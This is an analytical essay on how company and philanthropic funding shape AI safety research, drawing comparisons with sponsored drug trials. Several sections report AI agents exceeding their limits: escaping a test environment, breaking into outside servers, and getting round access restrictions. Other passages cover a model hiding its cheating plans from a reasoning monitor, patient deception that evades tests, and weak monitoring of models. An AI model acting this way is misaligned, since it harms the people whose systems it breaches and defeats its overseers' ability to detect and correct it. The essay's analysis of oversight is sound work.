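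The August report had a more serious gap. In it, Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of their training or safeguards.

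The three METR researchers had read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public version. Those examples led them to think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Whatever Anthropic's reason for omitting them, someone who read only the public version would have trusted the monitoring too much.

Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any of it. It did neither, and METR says the company's feedback changed none of the conclusions. That counts in Anthropic's favour, but the right is still a problem because the public might never learn of a review that a company blocked.

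METR had more access for its next assessment, but the public saw less of what it found. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free in the work. This time Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose any redactions and whether they mattered. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, but left METR free to share its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said the information it removed was confidential and could speed up other AI developers.

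The same work revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private wording. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of the August report said AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put its central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

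The public wording matched Anthropic's best estimate, so it wasn't false, but it left out the company's doubt. That doubt also mattered to METR's judgement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Some critics think METR is too close to Anthropic for any of this to reassure the public. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable personal ties to a client would normally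 be considered to have a conflict of interest.

These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but weaker reasons to dismiss its findings, since friendship with Anthropic's staff would make METR more likely to soften its criticisms than to invent them. Gyges also wrote a month before Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which announced employee-like access for a METR team and said that METR would publish its results. But as the November redactions show, even an evaluator with excellent access may be unable to share most of the evidence that persuaded it.

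### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator inside a company also depends on employees who are willing to talk. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. About a month later, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team.

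Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports what each side said. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She said the company had given her access to it for recruiting, and that its IT staff hadn't acted on her request to remove that access.

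Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. The three researchers OpenAI fired wrote in a joint letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

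OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no details. It did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face.

Outsiders can't settle this, because OpenAI hasn't published the evidence and the three former employees have an interest in their own account. METR's report was already out, but the dismissals could affect later ones. The three wrote that colleagues had become afraid to speak, and that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify giving auditors less access. Even if OpenAI had a good reason for every dismissal, employees who don't know which conversation with an auditor got a colleague fired have reason to say less.

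An earlier dispute at OpenAI was directly about publication. Wired reported in December 2025 that the company had become reluctant to release research on AI's economic harms, such as lost jobs, and that at least two members of its economic research team had left partly for this reason. One of them, Tom Cunningham, had told colleagues that the team faced a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. In an internal memo, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the company should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish research about them. OpenAI also said that it had expanded its economic research, but this doesn't address the allegation about which findings it chose to release.

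### Leaks and missing reports

Meta has released research suggesting that Facebook helps grieving people, improves longevity and gets voters to the polls. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* grants that these findings may all be true, but contrasts them with internal findings that became public only through leaks. In 2021, former employee Frances Haugen leaked documents that included research on Instagram's harm to teenagers' mental health. Meta replied that press reports had misrepresented the research and that, for most of the problems studied, more of the teenagers struggling with them said Instagram helped than said it made things worse.

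Four Meta staff members later gave Congress documents about children using its virtual reality headsets, including employee warnings dating back to 2017. They alleged that the company had deleted or edited evidence of harm, and that its lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data on child users. Meta said that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy. Privacy is a good reason to delete a child's personal details, but it doesn't explain withholding an anonymous summary of the harm, which the staff members say Meta did.

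Leaked documents are a selected sample too. Someone who leaks them to expose a harm has little reason to include studies that found no harm, so Meta's complaint about missing context can't be dismissed just because Meta made it.

Companies can also withhold information about a public failure. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes became hostile and threatened users. Microsoft said very long conversations could confuse the system, and limited their length. Casper and colleagues complain that Microsoft never published a report on the technical and organisational choices behind the behaviour, which could have helped other researchers avoid the same mistakes.

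### Findings that companies volunteered

Companies also publish results that a purely self-interested firm would probably hide. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model while penalizing it whenever its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. The model learned to leave the plan out of its reasoning and kept cheating. This result was unwelcome for OpenAI because the company relies on reading models' reasoning to catch misbehaviour.

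Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, or got around restrictions on access to data. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal impact.

A month earlier, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) had described four more serious cases, in which Claude broke into other organisations' systems during tests of its hacking skills. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. The report also gave the number of records Anthropic had searched, which is rare.

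Anthropic found three of the four cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed some transcripts of runs with internet access, which contained the fourth case. Staff noticed the omission only while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first pass flagged, and found the same four cases and no others as serious. This result is reassuring, but it relied on Claude to review Claude's own transcripts. The fourth case also suggests that an outside evaluator can improve a company's disclosures just by asking for records.

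Incidents like these are harder to hide than a bad test result, because the owners of the affected systems might discover them and go public. Anthropic's disclosure of a lapse inside the company is better evidence of openness, because outsiders would have had great difficulty discovering it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's August risk report disclosed that filters meant to stop Claude from helping people build biological weapons had not been running on contractors' conversations for eleven months.

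The table of contents of Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists other admissions from the same document, including direct training on misaligned behaviour and unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

A company that discloses an incident may still interpret it unfairly. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint about a letter Anthropic sent to Congress, which described the break-ins as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Anthropic later retreated from this, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. The configuration error explains how Claude reached real systems, but not everything it did there. As with sponsored drug trials, readers may do better to trust the reported results more than the company's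 conclusions.

An unfavourable finding deserves extra weight only if publishing it really goes against the company's interest. Anthropic presents itself as unusually careful and campaigns for AI regulation, so evidence that AI is dangerous can help its reputation and its arguments, though evidence that its own safeguards failed helps much less.

### Good reasons to withhold

Publishing some safety research in full could do harm. A full account of how a model helped with a biological weapon could help someone build one. Anthropic left out the names of the organisations in its October report because it didn't want to expose weaknesses in their systems and because they had asked not to be named. Its update on evaluators adds that some information is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing power and training.

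Commercial secrecy is the hardest of these reasons to judge. If faster AI progress is dangerous, keeping a method from competitors may make everyone safer, but it also preserves the company's lead. Secrecy has a drawback, according to Cotra, because companies learn about each other's safety methods mainly from public documents, which are rarely detailed enough to copy. But some details that would help a rival build a safer model may also help it build a more capable one.

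A list of the actions that a monitoring system misses would help an attacker much more than the share of actions it misses, which is most of what a reader needs to judge the system. Anthropic can therefore have good security reasons for removing particular examples without having a good reason to leave readers with too favourable an impression of its monitoring.

Evaluators can partly correct that impression if they are allowed to disclose which way the hidden evidence points, as METR did in October. This is harder when the evidence is ambiguous. METR says that much of what Anthropic redacted in November had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

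### What individual cases can show

The cases above show that companies sometimes withhold unfavourable results and sometimes publish them, but not how often they do either. The public sees every result a company publishes, but only those withheld results that somebody leaks or an evaluator uncovers. If a company published 10 of its 20 unfavourable results, and one in ten of those it withheld came out, the public would see 10 published results and only one withheld result.

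| Results the company publishes | Withheld results that come out, on average | Share of known results that the company volunteered |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 0.2 | 99% |
| 10 of 20 | 1 | 91% |
| 2 of 20 | 1.8 | 53% |

A list of known cases tends to make companies look more open than they are, because it leaves out the results that stayed hidden. On such a list, even a company that hides nine in ten of its unfavourable results can appear to have volunteered about half of them.

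Comparisons between companies are also unreliable because a company that published no risk reports would have no reporting errors on record. Many of the faults described here are Anthropic's, partly because Anthropic publishes so much for others to check. For example, METR could catch the miscounted survey answer only because Anthropic had reported its survey.

The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, a hacking exercise with internet access on and some of the usual safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. That is 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 35%, and the rate applies only to that exercise under those conditions. Readers can calculate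 it because the institute disclosed all 43 runs, including the 34 in which the model took no such actions.

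## Telling legitimate priorities from capture in AI safety funding

A company could publish all its safety results and still mislead people if it funded only studies likely to produce favourable ones. But no funder can pay for everything, so favouring some topics does not by itself prove bias. It is hard to tell sensible priorities from epistemic capture, in which a field's questions, methods or conclusions follow its funders' interests instead of the evidence.

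### Direction and distortion

Butos and McQuade (2012) write in *Nonneutralities in Science Funding* that "it is impossible to fund science in general". All funding therefore affects which questions scientists work on. They distinguish this from distortion, in which a funder interferes with how scientists publish, cite and criticize each other's work. They think distortion is more likely when a few large funders dominate. They argue that funding does not affect whether the resulting knowledge is valid as long as the normal process of publication, citation and criticism survives.

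A funder can capture a field even when scientists share all their results and nobody interferes with them. In Holman and Bruner's simulation, a company can lead such scientists to the worse drug by choosing whom to fund. The effects of the funder's choices are a better test. A funder sets priorities when it decides which questions scientists should answer first. It captures the field, deliberately or not, when its choices make scientists likely to reach one answer whether or not it is true, or keep an unwelcome question from being asked.

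Counting a field's output won't distinguish legitimate priorities from capture. *What, Me Worry?* (2021) compares two groups of scholars who study partnerships between companies and universities. Research policy scholars, many of them in business schools, mostly find the partnerships beneficial, while philosophers of science mostly find them corrosive. Two reviews, one from each group, each have over 100 references but share none. The policy scholars measure success largely by publications, journal rankings and patents. Joel Morganroth, who published many papers on antiarrhythmic drugs, would probably have done well by these measures.

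### The case for company-led research

Holden Karnofsky co-founded Coefficient Giving and joined Anthropic in 2025. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he argues that some ways of reducing AI risk are open only "if you're a competitive frontier AI company". Such a company can develop cheap safety measures that its rivals might adopt, test policies that regulators could later require, and gather evidence about what the most advanced models can do. Karnofsky's wife is a co-founder and the president of Anthropic, so he has a large financial stake in the company.

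Part of the argument is about access. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that many researchers feel they have to work in industry to study the best models. Access also varies within companies, and some employees report having little more than academics. Companies also have the computing power. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that Anthropic describes its own as "a single, fungible pool", so it can move chips from customers to safety research. Companies also know how people use their models. Some of the experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) doubted the rigour and neutrality of industry research, but the study also stresses the value of companies' data and research talent.

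A company also benefits when its systems work. If its model deletes customers' files, they will soon complain and the company will lose business, so it has a good reason to fund honest research on that kind of failure. It has less reason to fund research on a catastrophe that has never happened. It may even have a reason to avoid research on a harm like dependence on a chatbot, because dependence can keep customers paying and be mistaken for loyalty.

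### The case that companies capture the field

Karnofsky favours safety measures that place little burden on companies, because competitors are more likely to adopt them. A critic could say this preference limits which questions get asked, since such measures don't require a company to slow down. Karnofsky accepts that these measures aren't enough and says government policy has to play an important role in getting the risk low.

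Researchers can study slowing AI development. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a company that divides its chips between customers, safety research and capability research (work on making models more powerful). He compares taking extra chips for safety from customers with taking them from capability research, judging by how much service customers lose. Using figures from one frontier company's 2026 accounts, he finds that customers lose less when the chips come from capability research. The result depends on assumed levels of risk, but a company competing to build the strongest model has little reason to fund research on this kind of question.

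Companies also have a reason to prefer safety research that improves their products. Suppose two projects need the same number of chips, but one also produces commercial benefits worth 80% of its cost. The company can run five projects like that for the net cost of one without commercial benefits. It would therefore fund mostly commercial safety research even if it thought both kinds were equally good for safety.

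Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, argues in *What just happened?* that something like this has already happened. Researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic presented reinforcement learning from human feedback as alignment work. The technique, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, also helped turn language models into products people wanted to use. Ngo sees little difference between this work and what "a prescient capabilities-maximizer" would have done.

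Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method, has argued that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good conversations instead. Ngo cites an OpenAI result in which raters preferred a model trained on ratings to one that had learned from examples and had over 100 times as many parameters, though the first model had trained on similar raters' preferences, which may have given it an advantage. The result is good evidence that the method was commercially valuable, but it doesn't show that researchers chose the method for that reason or that it did nothing for safety.

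Some methods also tend to produce reassuring results. Casper and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ren and colleagues, which found that many benchmarks meant to measure harmlessness mostly reflected a model's general ability. A company that relied on such a benchmark would see its safety score rise with each more capable model, even if it had done no safety research.

Careers may have a wider effect than any single method. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, guesses that over half of the talent in AI safety works at frontier companies. In comments on *do not conquer what you cannot defend*, he says that the field's sense of how hard alignment is therefore depends heavily on those companies' incentives. This is his impression, and nobody seems to have measured it. But a former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's publication review "definitely shapes what projects people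 are even willing to take on". Ngo recalls that, without being told to, he voted down a post about the alignment community's reluctance to criticize AI companies, probably because he feared alienating OpenAI.

### Funders with a worldview

Philanthropists don't sell AI models, but they can favour research that fits their beliefs about AI. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI systems, calls the philanthropic community "not ideologically neutral" because it makes particular assumptions about what the risks are and when they will arrive. Coefficient, for example, clearly sets a direction for research by filtering out proposals unrelated to catastrophic risk. That priority is legitimate as long as nobody concludes from the resulting research that AI's other harms are small.

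A funder worried about catastrophe might also favour methods that tend to produce alarming results. Transformer quotes a paper that compares research on "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, with studies of ape language from 50 years ago. The paper says that a small, close-knit group writes most of the scheming research, and warns that worried researchers may read too much into a model's behaviour. Coefficient is Transformer's main funder, so publishing this criticism went somewhat against the outlet's interest. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), a 2024 ethnography of the field by Ahmed and colleagues found a community that relied heavily on trust and reputation and risked becoming a monoculture.

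Concentrated funding makes this worse, because a researcher who disagrees with the main funder may have no other funder to apply to. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* says that Coefficient gives at least ten times as much to AI safety as almost any other funder. Manifund's figures suggest that the gap between Coefficient and the largest other funders is smaller than that.

A philanthropic funder can change its mind more easily than a company can. Roughly half of the $2 billion that Coefficient expects to give away in 2026 is going to global health charities, according to The Next Web. If Coefficient became convinced that AI was safe, it could spend its AI money on malaria, whereas Anthropic could not easily stop being an AI company. But the people Coefficient pays to work on AI safety could lose their funding, so they have a reason to resist that conclusion. Philanthropists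 also get less corrective feedback than companies, because they have no customers to lose when they back a bad idea.

The two kinds of funder also overlap. Karnofsky moved from one to the other. The OpenAI Foundation hired one of Coefficient's staff to lead its work on disease prevention, and the two organisations exchange information. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI brought in outside groups including Redwood Research, which Coefficient funds. It matters that Redwood doesn't depend on OpenAI for its main funding. But when a company and a philanthropist agree about AI, they may not have reached their views independently.

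### How well industrial selection fits

Industrial selection needs scientists with different methods, a system that rewards productivity, and a funder that can pick the methods it likes.

AI safety easily meets the condition about methods, because its methods vary enough to give a funder plenty to choose between. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind writes that his team had been trying to reverse-engineer models completely, to learn how their internal workings produce their behaviour. It now prefers work that it can check on today's models. One reason for the change was an Anthropic study of whether Claude recognized when it was being tested, in which a simple technique did better than complex ones.

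Productivity also matters, and computing power increases it, much as the company's money did in Holman and Bruner's simulation. Some evidence from other fields also supports the mechanism that made merit-based public funding backfire in their model. *What, Me Worry?* cites a 2018 study in which moderate work with industry improved academics' reputations and their ability to win public grants, but very close involvement hurt their reputations.

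New researchers learn methods from established ones, often through fellowships and mentoring. 80,000 Hours says in an interview with Nanda that he has mentored about 50 people in four years, and that about seven of them now do important work at frontier companies. Growth can spread methods faster than retirement does. In the earlier illustration of Holman and Bruner's model, the share of scientists with company funding rose from 27% to 47% once the community had replaced all its members. If the community instead doubled, with newcomers copying methods in the same way, the share would reach 37% without anyone leaving. A second doubling would bring it to 47%.

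The evidence that funders select by method is much weaker. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, has called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability, Nanda's field, "misguided", and attributes it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe give a more ordinary explanation in a 2024 paper: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Nanda's change of course shows that a team inside a company can move away from a fashionable method when its results disappoint. But the change also moved his team towards work on current models, which a company might have wanted anyway.

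### Where the model fits badly

A drug company in the model only wants to show that its drug works, but an AI company's interests are less simple. Transformer accuses AI companies of using alarm as marketing, by warning that powerful AI could be catastrophic and then presenting themselves as the responsible people to build it. If that is right, an observer looking for bias should concentrate on a company's findings about its own current products, where its interest is clearer.

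Rival companies also have opposed interests. OpenAI would gain if researchers found a serious fault in Claude, just as one antidepressant maker gained when a competitor's drug did badly. This rivalry should protect the field against claims that favour only one company, but it gives little protection against claims that suit all of them, such as the claim that current safety methods are good enough for AI development to continue.

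A safety researcher who falls out with one AI company can also try another, a nonprofit or a government institute. Roger Winkle had no friendlier company to turn to when his contracts ended, because the makers of antiarrhythmic drugs shared an interest in the suppression theory. But researchers take their methods with them, so competing employers can end up with much the same approach. According to Ngo, DeepMind began a serious push on language models only after Geoffrey Irving arrived from OpenAI, and Irving then led work there on training a model from human feedback. Jan Leike has worked at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

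A reply to Ngo's essay describes a kind of selection that the model leaves out. A researcher from the group ACS writes that in 2023 the group noticed several easy ways to make language models more capable, and chose not to publish or pursue them. ACS then struggled to find funding and keep staff. The researcher writes, "You get ~zero credit for steps not taken". The funding trouble may have had other causes. But if funders reward visible results, they will favour people who publish over people who hold back, whatever either believe about safety.

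### Checks an observer could apply

The models suggest several ways to tell priorities from capture without having to read a funder's mind.

A funder that wants to know whether models are safe should judge a method more by how much its results depend on the truth than by which result it is likely to give. Suppose one method gives a reassuring result for 95% of safe models and 90% of unsafe ones, while another does so for 80% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones. A reassuring result from the first method raises the odds that a model is safe by only about 6%, while one from the second multiplies them by four. A funder that keeps paying for the first method when the second is available probably wants reassurance more than information.

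An observer can also check whether researchers with unwelcome results get to publish them and get funded again. The drug companies failed this check with Winkle. The check requires more than a few cases and a comparison with researchers whose results were welcome, because some of them lose their funding too. It leaves out researchers who never got funding and results that the funder kept quiet.

A third check is whether independently funded groups reach different conclusions on the same question. A persistent difference is a reason to look for bias on one side or the other. Agreement is weaker evidence against bias, because the groups may share staff, a worldview or, as in cardiology, a method.

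Finally, a funder should be able to name in advance a finding that would change its plans. Ngo proposes a version of this in which individuals state the beliefs behind their main decisions, then say publicly when those beliefs turn out wrong or their reasons change. He prefers individual statements because no particular person is accountable for a group's statement. The check takes little effort, and it works on philanthropists as well as companies. Someone at Coefficient could say what evidence would make catastrophic risk a lower priority, and someone at OpenAI could say what test result would stop a release. A vague answer wouldn't prove capture, since people often don't know what would change their minds, but repeatedly broken commitments would be hard to explain as legitimate priorities.

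### Paying for tests that catch only some failures

If a company pays outsiders to look for bad behaviour in each new model before release, their tests would miss a kind of failure that Karnofsky describes. He says a model seeking power might do best to be helpful and harmless until people had put it in charge of almost everything.

Suppose a new model has a 20% chance of a careless fault, which tests can detect, and a 10% chance of a patient one, which they can't. The standard test catches 90% of careless faults. It also wrongly fails 5% of sound models, and it can't distinguish a model with a patient fault from a sound one. The table shows the chance that the model has either fault after it passes several tests, assuming each test is an independent attempt.

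| Standard tests passed | Real chance of a fault | Chance according to a reader who thinks the test catches 90% of both kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 14.7% | 4.3% |
| 2 | 12.7% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 0.05% |

The first test is worth its cost because it halves the risk. After two passes, a third test has only about a 1 in 400 chance of catching a careless fault, and no number of passes can bring the risk below 12.5%. A different method that caught 40% of patient faults would have about a 1 in 20 chance of finding one if it replaced the third test. If the two kinds of fault were equally bad, this method would be worth buying instead of the third test even at nearly twenty times the price.

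For a company, paying for the standard test is a reasonable priority at first, but it looks more like capture the longer the company keeps buying that test while refusing to fund the alternative. There could still be an innocent explanation, for example if the alternative doesn't exist yet or nobody knows whether it works. The company could support that explanation by paying for research to develop the alternative. Hiring more evaluators to run the standard test would not support it, even if they were all independent and all agreed.

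*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* describes a real case of this kind, in which Meta gives four outside laboratories data on teenagers' use of its platform but doesn't let them request the specific posts the teenagers saw. Meta's own research had found that 10.5% of what teenagers with body image problems saw was related to eating disorders, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. The outside researchers can do honest work and publish all of it, but they can't find that harm. Privacy might justify the restriction, but the project's results still shouldn't be treated as evidence that the posts are harmless.

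AI researchers can create the fault they are looking for, which gives them an advantage over researchers who study teenagers or drugs. Karnofsky's list of useful projects includes training models to be deceptive and then testing whether researchers can detect it. If evaluators didn't know which models had the planted fault, the share they caught would show roughly how often their test detects it. This estimate might be too optimistic, since a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arose by accident. But a funder that had never asked for such a trial would have little basis for saying what it means when a model passes the test.

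## Arrangements that separate funders from results

A funder can influence which scientists get money, which results the public sees, and how readers judge those results. Most remedies address only one of these. Medicine has tried more remedies than other fields, so most of the evidence about what works comes from drug trials.

### Registering trials in advance

Researchers register a trial by filing a public record, before they recruit patients, of what they will test and which result will count as the main outcome. Readers can then notice if the results never appear, and the researchers can't measure ten things and later present the most flattering one as the main outcome. Leading medical journals made registration a condition of publication in 2005, and a 2007 US law also required many trials to post their results.

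*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of heart drugs and supplements funded by a US public agency. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 was registered in advance, and 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome. All 25 later trials were registered, and only 2 (8%) showed one.

Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than the main one. If researchers had been free to choose the main outcome after seeing the results, between 12 and 14 of the 25 could have reported success, depending on whether the two trials that succeeded on their original main outcome are among the 12. That is 48% to 56%, close to the earlier rate.

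Other changes around 2000 could also have caused the drop. Kaplan and Irvin rule out some of them. The later trials used placebos about as often as the earlier ones, and 23 of the 25 had company money or free drugs, which should have made favourable results more common. Newer treatments may also have added less to existing care, which is harder to rule out. Kaplan and Irvin's tables give this some support. Among trials whose main outcome was death from any cause, which nobody can redefine, three of five succeeded before 2000 and none of four did afterwards. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that 33 of 120 very large trials (28%) significantly favoured the treatment, so the later heart trials succeeded less often than is usual even for very large trials. Registration probably explains only part of the drop.

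Evidence from company drug trials is more relevant to sponsorship. Decker and Ottaviani (2023), in *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials*, looked at trials done before a drug's approval. Among trials not registered in advance, the number of results jumped just past the threshold for statistical significance, a sign that someone had been selecting or adjusting them. Trials registered in advance showed no such jump.

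Registration also seems to have narrowed the gap between sponsors. In Oostrom's comparison of psychiatric drugs, a drug did better by 0.22 standard deviations when its maker sponsored the trial, but the advantage was about 0.07 in trials published after 2005. It was roughly zero in preregistered trials, though this estimate is imprecise. Oostrom cautions that the 2007 law and changing attitudes to openness could also have narrowed the gap.

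Registration alone is not enough. In a 2010 study of more than 500 drug trials on the US registry, all finished by 2006, industry-funded trials were still the most likely to report positive outcomes, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

### How results still go missing

In April 2026 the FDA reminded more than 2,200 companies and researchers to post trial results. Al-Faruque (2026), in *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*, reports that 29.6% of the trials that were very likely required by law to post results had posted none. The FDA can fine offenders up to $10,000 a day, but its website listed no fines in the previous five years. A full year of fines at that maximum would total $3.65 million, about a tenth of the $35 million that Oostrom gives as the average cost of a late-stage trial.

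The FDA's commissioner accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results, but two lawyers who advise companies told Al-Faruque that many forget the deadline or don't know about it. Both explanations could be right, and readers can't tell from the register which applies to a particular trial. They can see that a result is missing, which was impossible for most of the older antidepressant trials without the FDA's files.

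Researchers can also post a result but change which outcome they emphasise. *Trial registration and selective outcome reporting in 585 clinical trials* examined trials of drugs for nausea after surgery. Of the 15 major discrepancies between register and article whose effect could be assessed, 12 favoured a statistically significant result. Readers can catch such changes, but only if someone compares the article with the register.

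*Registration of published randomized trials* pooled nine studies and found that 59% of industry-supported trials had been registered, compared with 43% of others. A reader who dismissed every unregistered trial would therefore dismiss a larger share of trials without industry support than of trials with it.

### Reform as an arms race

Holman argues that nobody should expect a permanent fix, because reformers and companies are in an asymmetric arms race. Each side responds to the other's last move, and safeguards become less reliable as companies learn to work around them.

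Around 1960, the American distributor of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, sent 2.5 million tablets to 1,267 doctors in what it called a trial. Its marketing department designed the exercise, and the company told its sales staff that doctors "need not report results if they don't want to". Congress responded by requiring well-controlled studies by qualified experts. The resulting review of older drugs took 7% of them off the market and restricted the promotion of half.

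Companies now needed good trials, and at first mostly hired universities to run them. But academics worked slowly and sometimes pursued questions that could hurt sales, as Roger Winkle did with encainide. From the 1970s, private contract research firms offered to run trials faster and with the sponsor's needs in mind. Universities carried out 80% of industry's research in 1990 and less than 40% by 2000. The new trials met the formal standards, often better than independent trials did, but they gave sponsors more control over the questions and the results.

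Holman concludes that reformers should judge a policy by how hard it is to manipulate, not only by how rigorous the research looks. *Sex Drugs and Corporate Ventriloquism* (Holman and Geislar 2018) applies this test to a proposal to give ordinary citizens a larger role in science, using the case of flibanserin, a drug for low sexual desire in women. The FDA rejected the drug twice, then approved it in 2015 after a campaign, partly funded by its manufacturer, in which patients and women's groups accused the agency of sexism. A company can manipulate a rule meant to give patients a voice by choosing which patients are heard.

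The arms-race account is easy to overstate, because a safeguard that companies partly evade can still leave the public better off, as the 1962 rules did. The account is most useful for predicting when companies will try to control research. They had little reason to control randomized trials until regulators and doctors began to rely on them. If safety tests come to determine whether an AI company can release a model, the pressure on those tests should grow.

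### Pooled money under independent control

A funder can also let others choose the researchers. The Health Effects Institute in Boston, which studies air pollution, has worked this way since 1980. The US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle makers have usually each paid about half of its core budget. In 1980, US law had recently barred vehicle makers from using emission controls that posed an unreasonable risk to health, so they needed evidence that regulators would believe.

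Neither sponsor picks the scientists. An independent board, first led by the former Watergate prosecutor Archibald Cox, oversees the institute. One committee chooses and supervises the projects, and a second committee, which had no part in choosing them, reviews the final reports. The institute publishes the second committee's comments along with the results, regardless of which sponsor the results favor.

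The institute's best-known project went against the vehicle makers' interests. In 1993, Harvard researchers reported that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted of six American cities than in the least polluted. Industry groups demanded the raw data, but the researchers had promised the participants confidentiality. They gave the institute access instead, and in 2000 its team reanalyzed the data and put the figure at 28%. Two years later, researchers funded by the institute found that a software setting had inflated their own estimate of how daily pollution affects deaths. The institute published the corrected estimate, which was about a third lower.

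These cases show that the institute can publish results unwelcome to either side. But nobody has compared its studies with similar ones funded differently, the way Oostrom did for drugs. The institute also remains exposed to industrial distraction, because its sponsors help discuss its priorities and can stop funding it.

Companies can set up a fund that looks independent and still control what it supports. In 1988 three tobacco companies set up the Center for Indoor Air Research, which had a scientific board and outside peer reviewers, but tobacco executives approved some of its projects without that review. Anyone judging a pooled fund for AI safety would need to ask whether all of the money goes through the independent committee.

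Some funders award grants by lottery, so a committee doesn't make the final choice. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used a lottery since 2013 for grants of NZ$150,000, drawing from proposals that reviewers consider workable and potentially transformative. In a survey of applicants, 63% supported the lottery for these grants, but 40% wanted it for other kinds. The British Academy began drawing lots for its small grants in 2022, and the Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots to choose between proposals that reviewers can't rank.

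Random funding weakened industrial selection in Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto's simulation. None of these lotteries was designed to do that, though, and nobody seems to have measured whether they do. A company could still give extra money to winners whose methods suited its interests.

### What declarations of interest miss

Researchers need funding declarations to compare sponsored studies with independent ones, and a public agency would need them if it wanted to ignore company-funded research. The experiments on doctors suggested that declarations help individual readers less.

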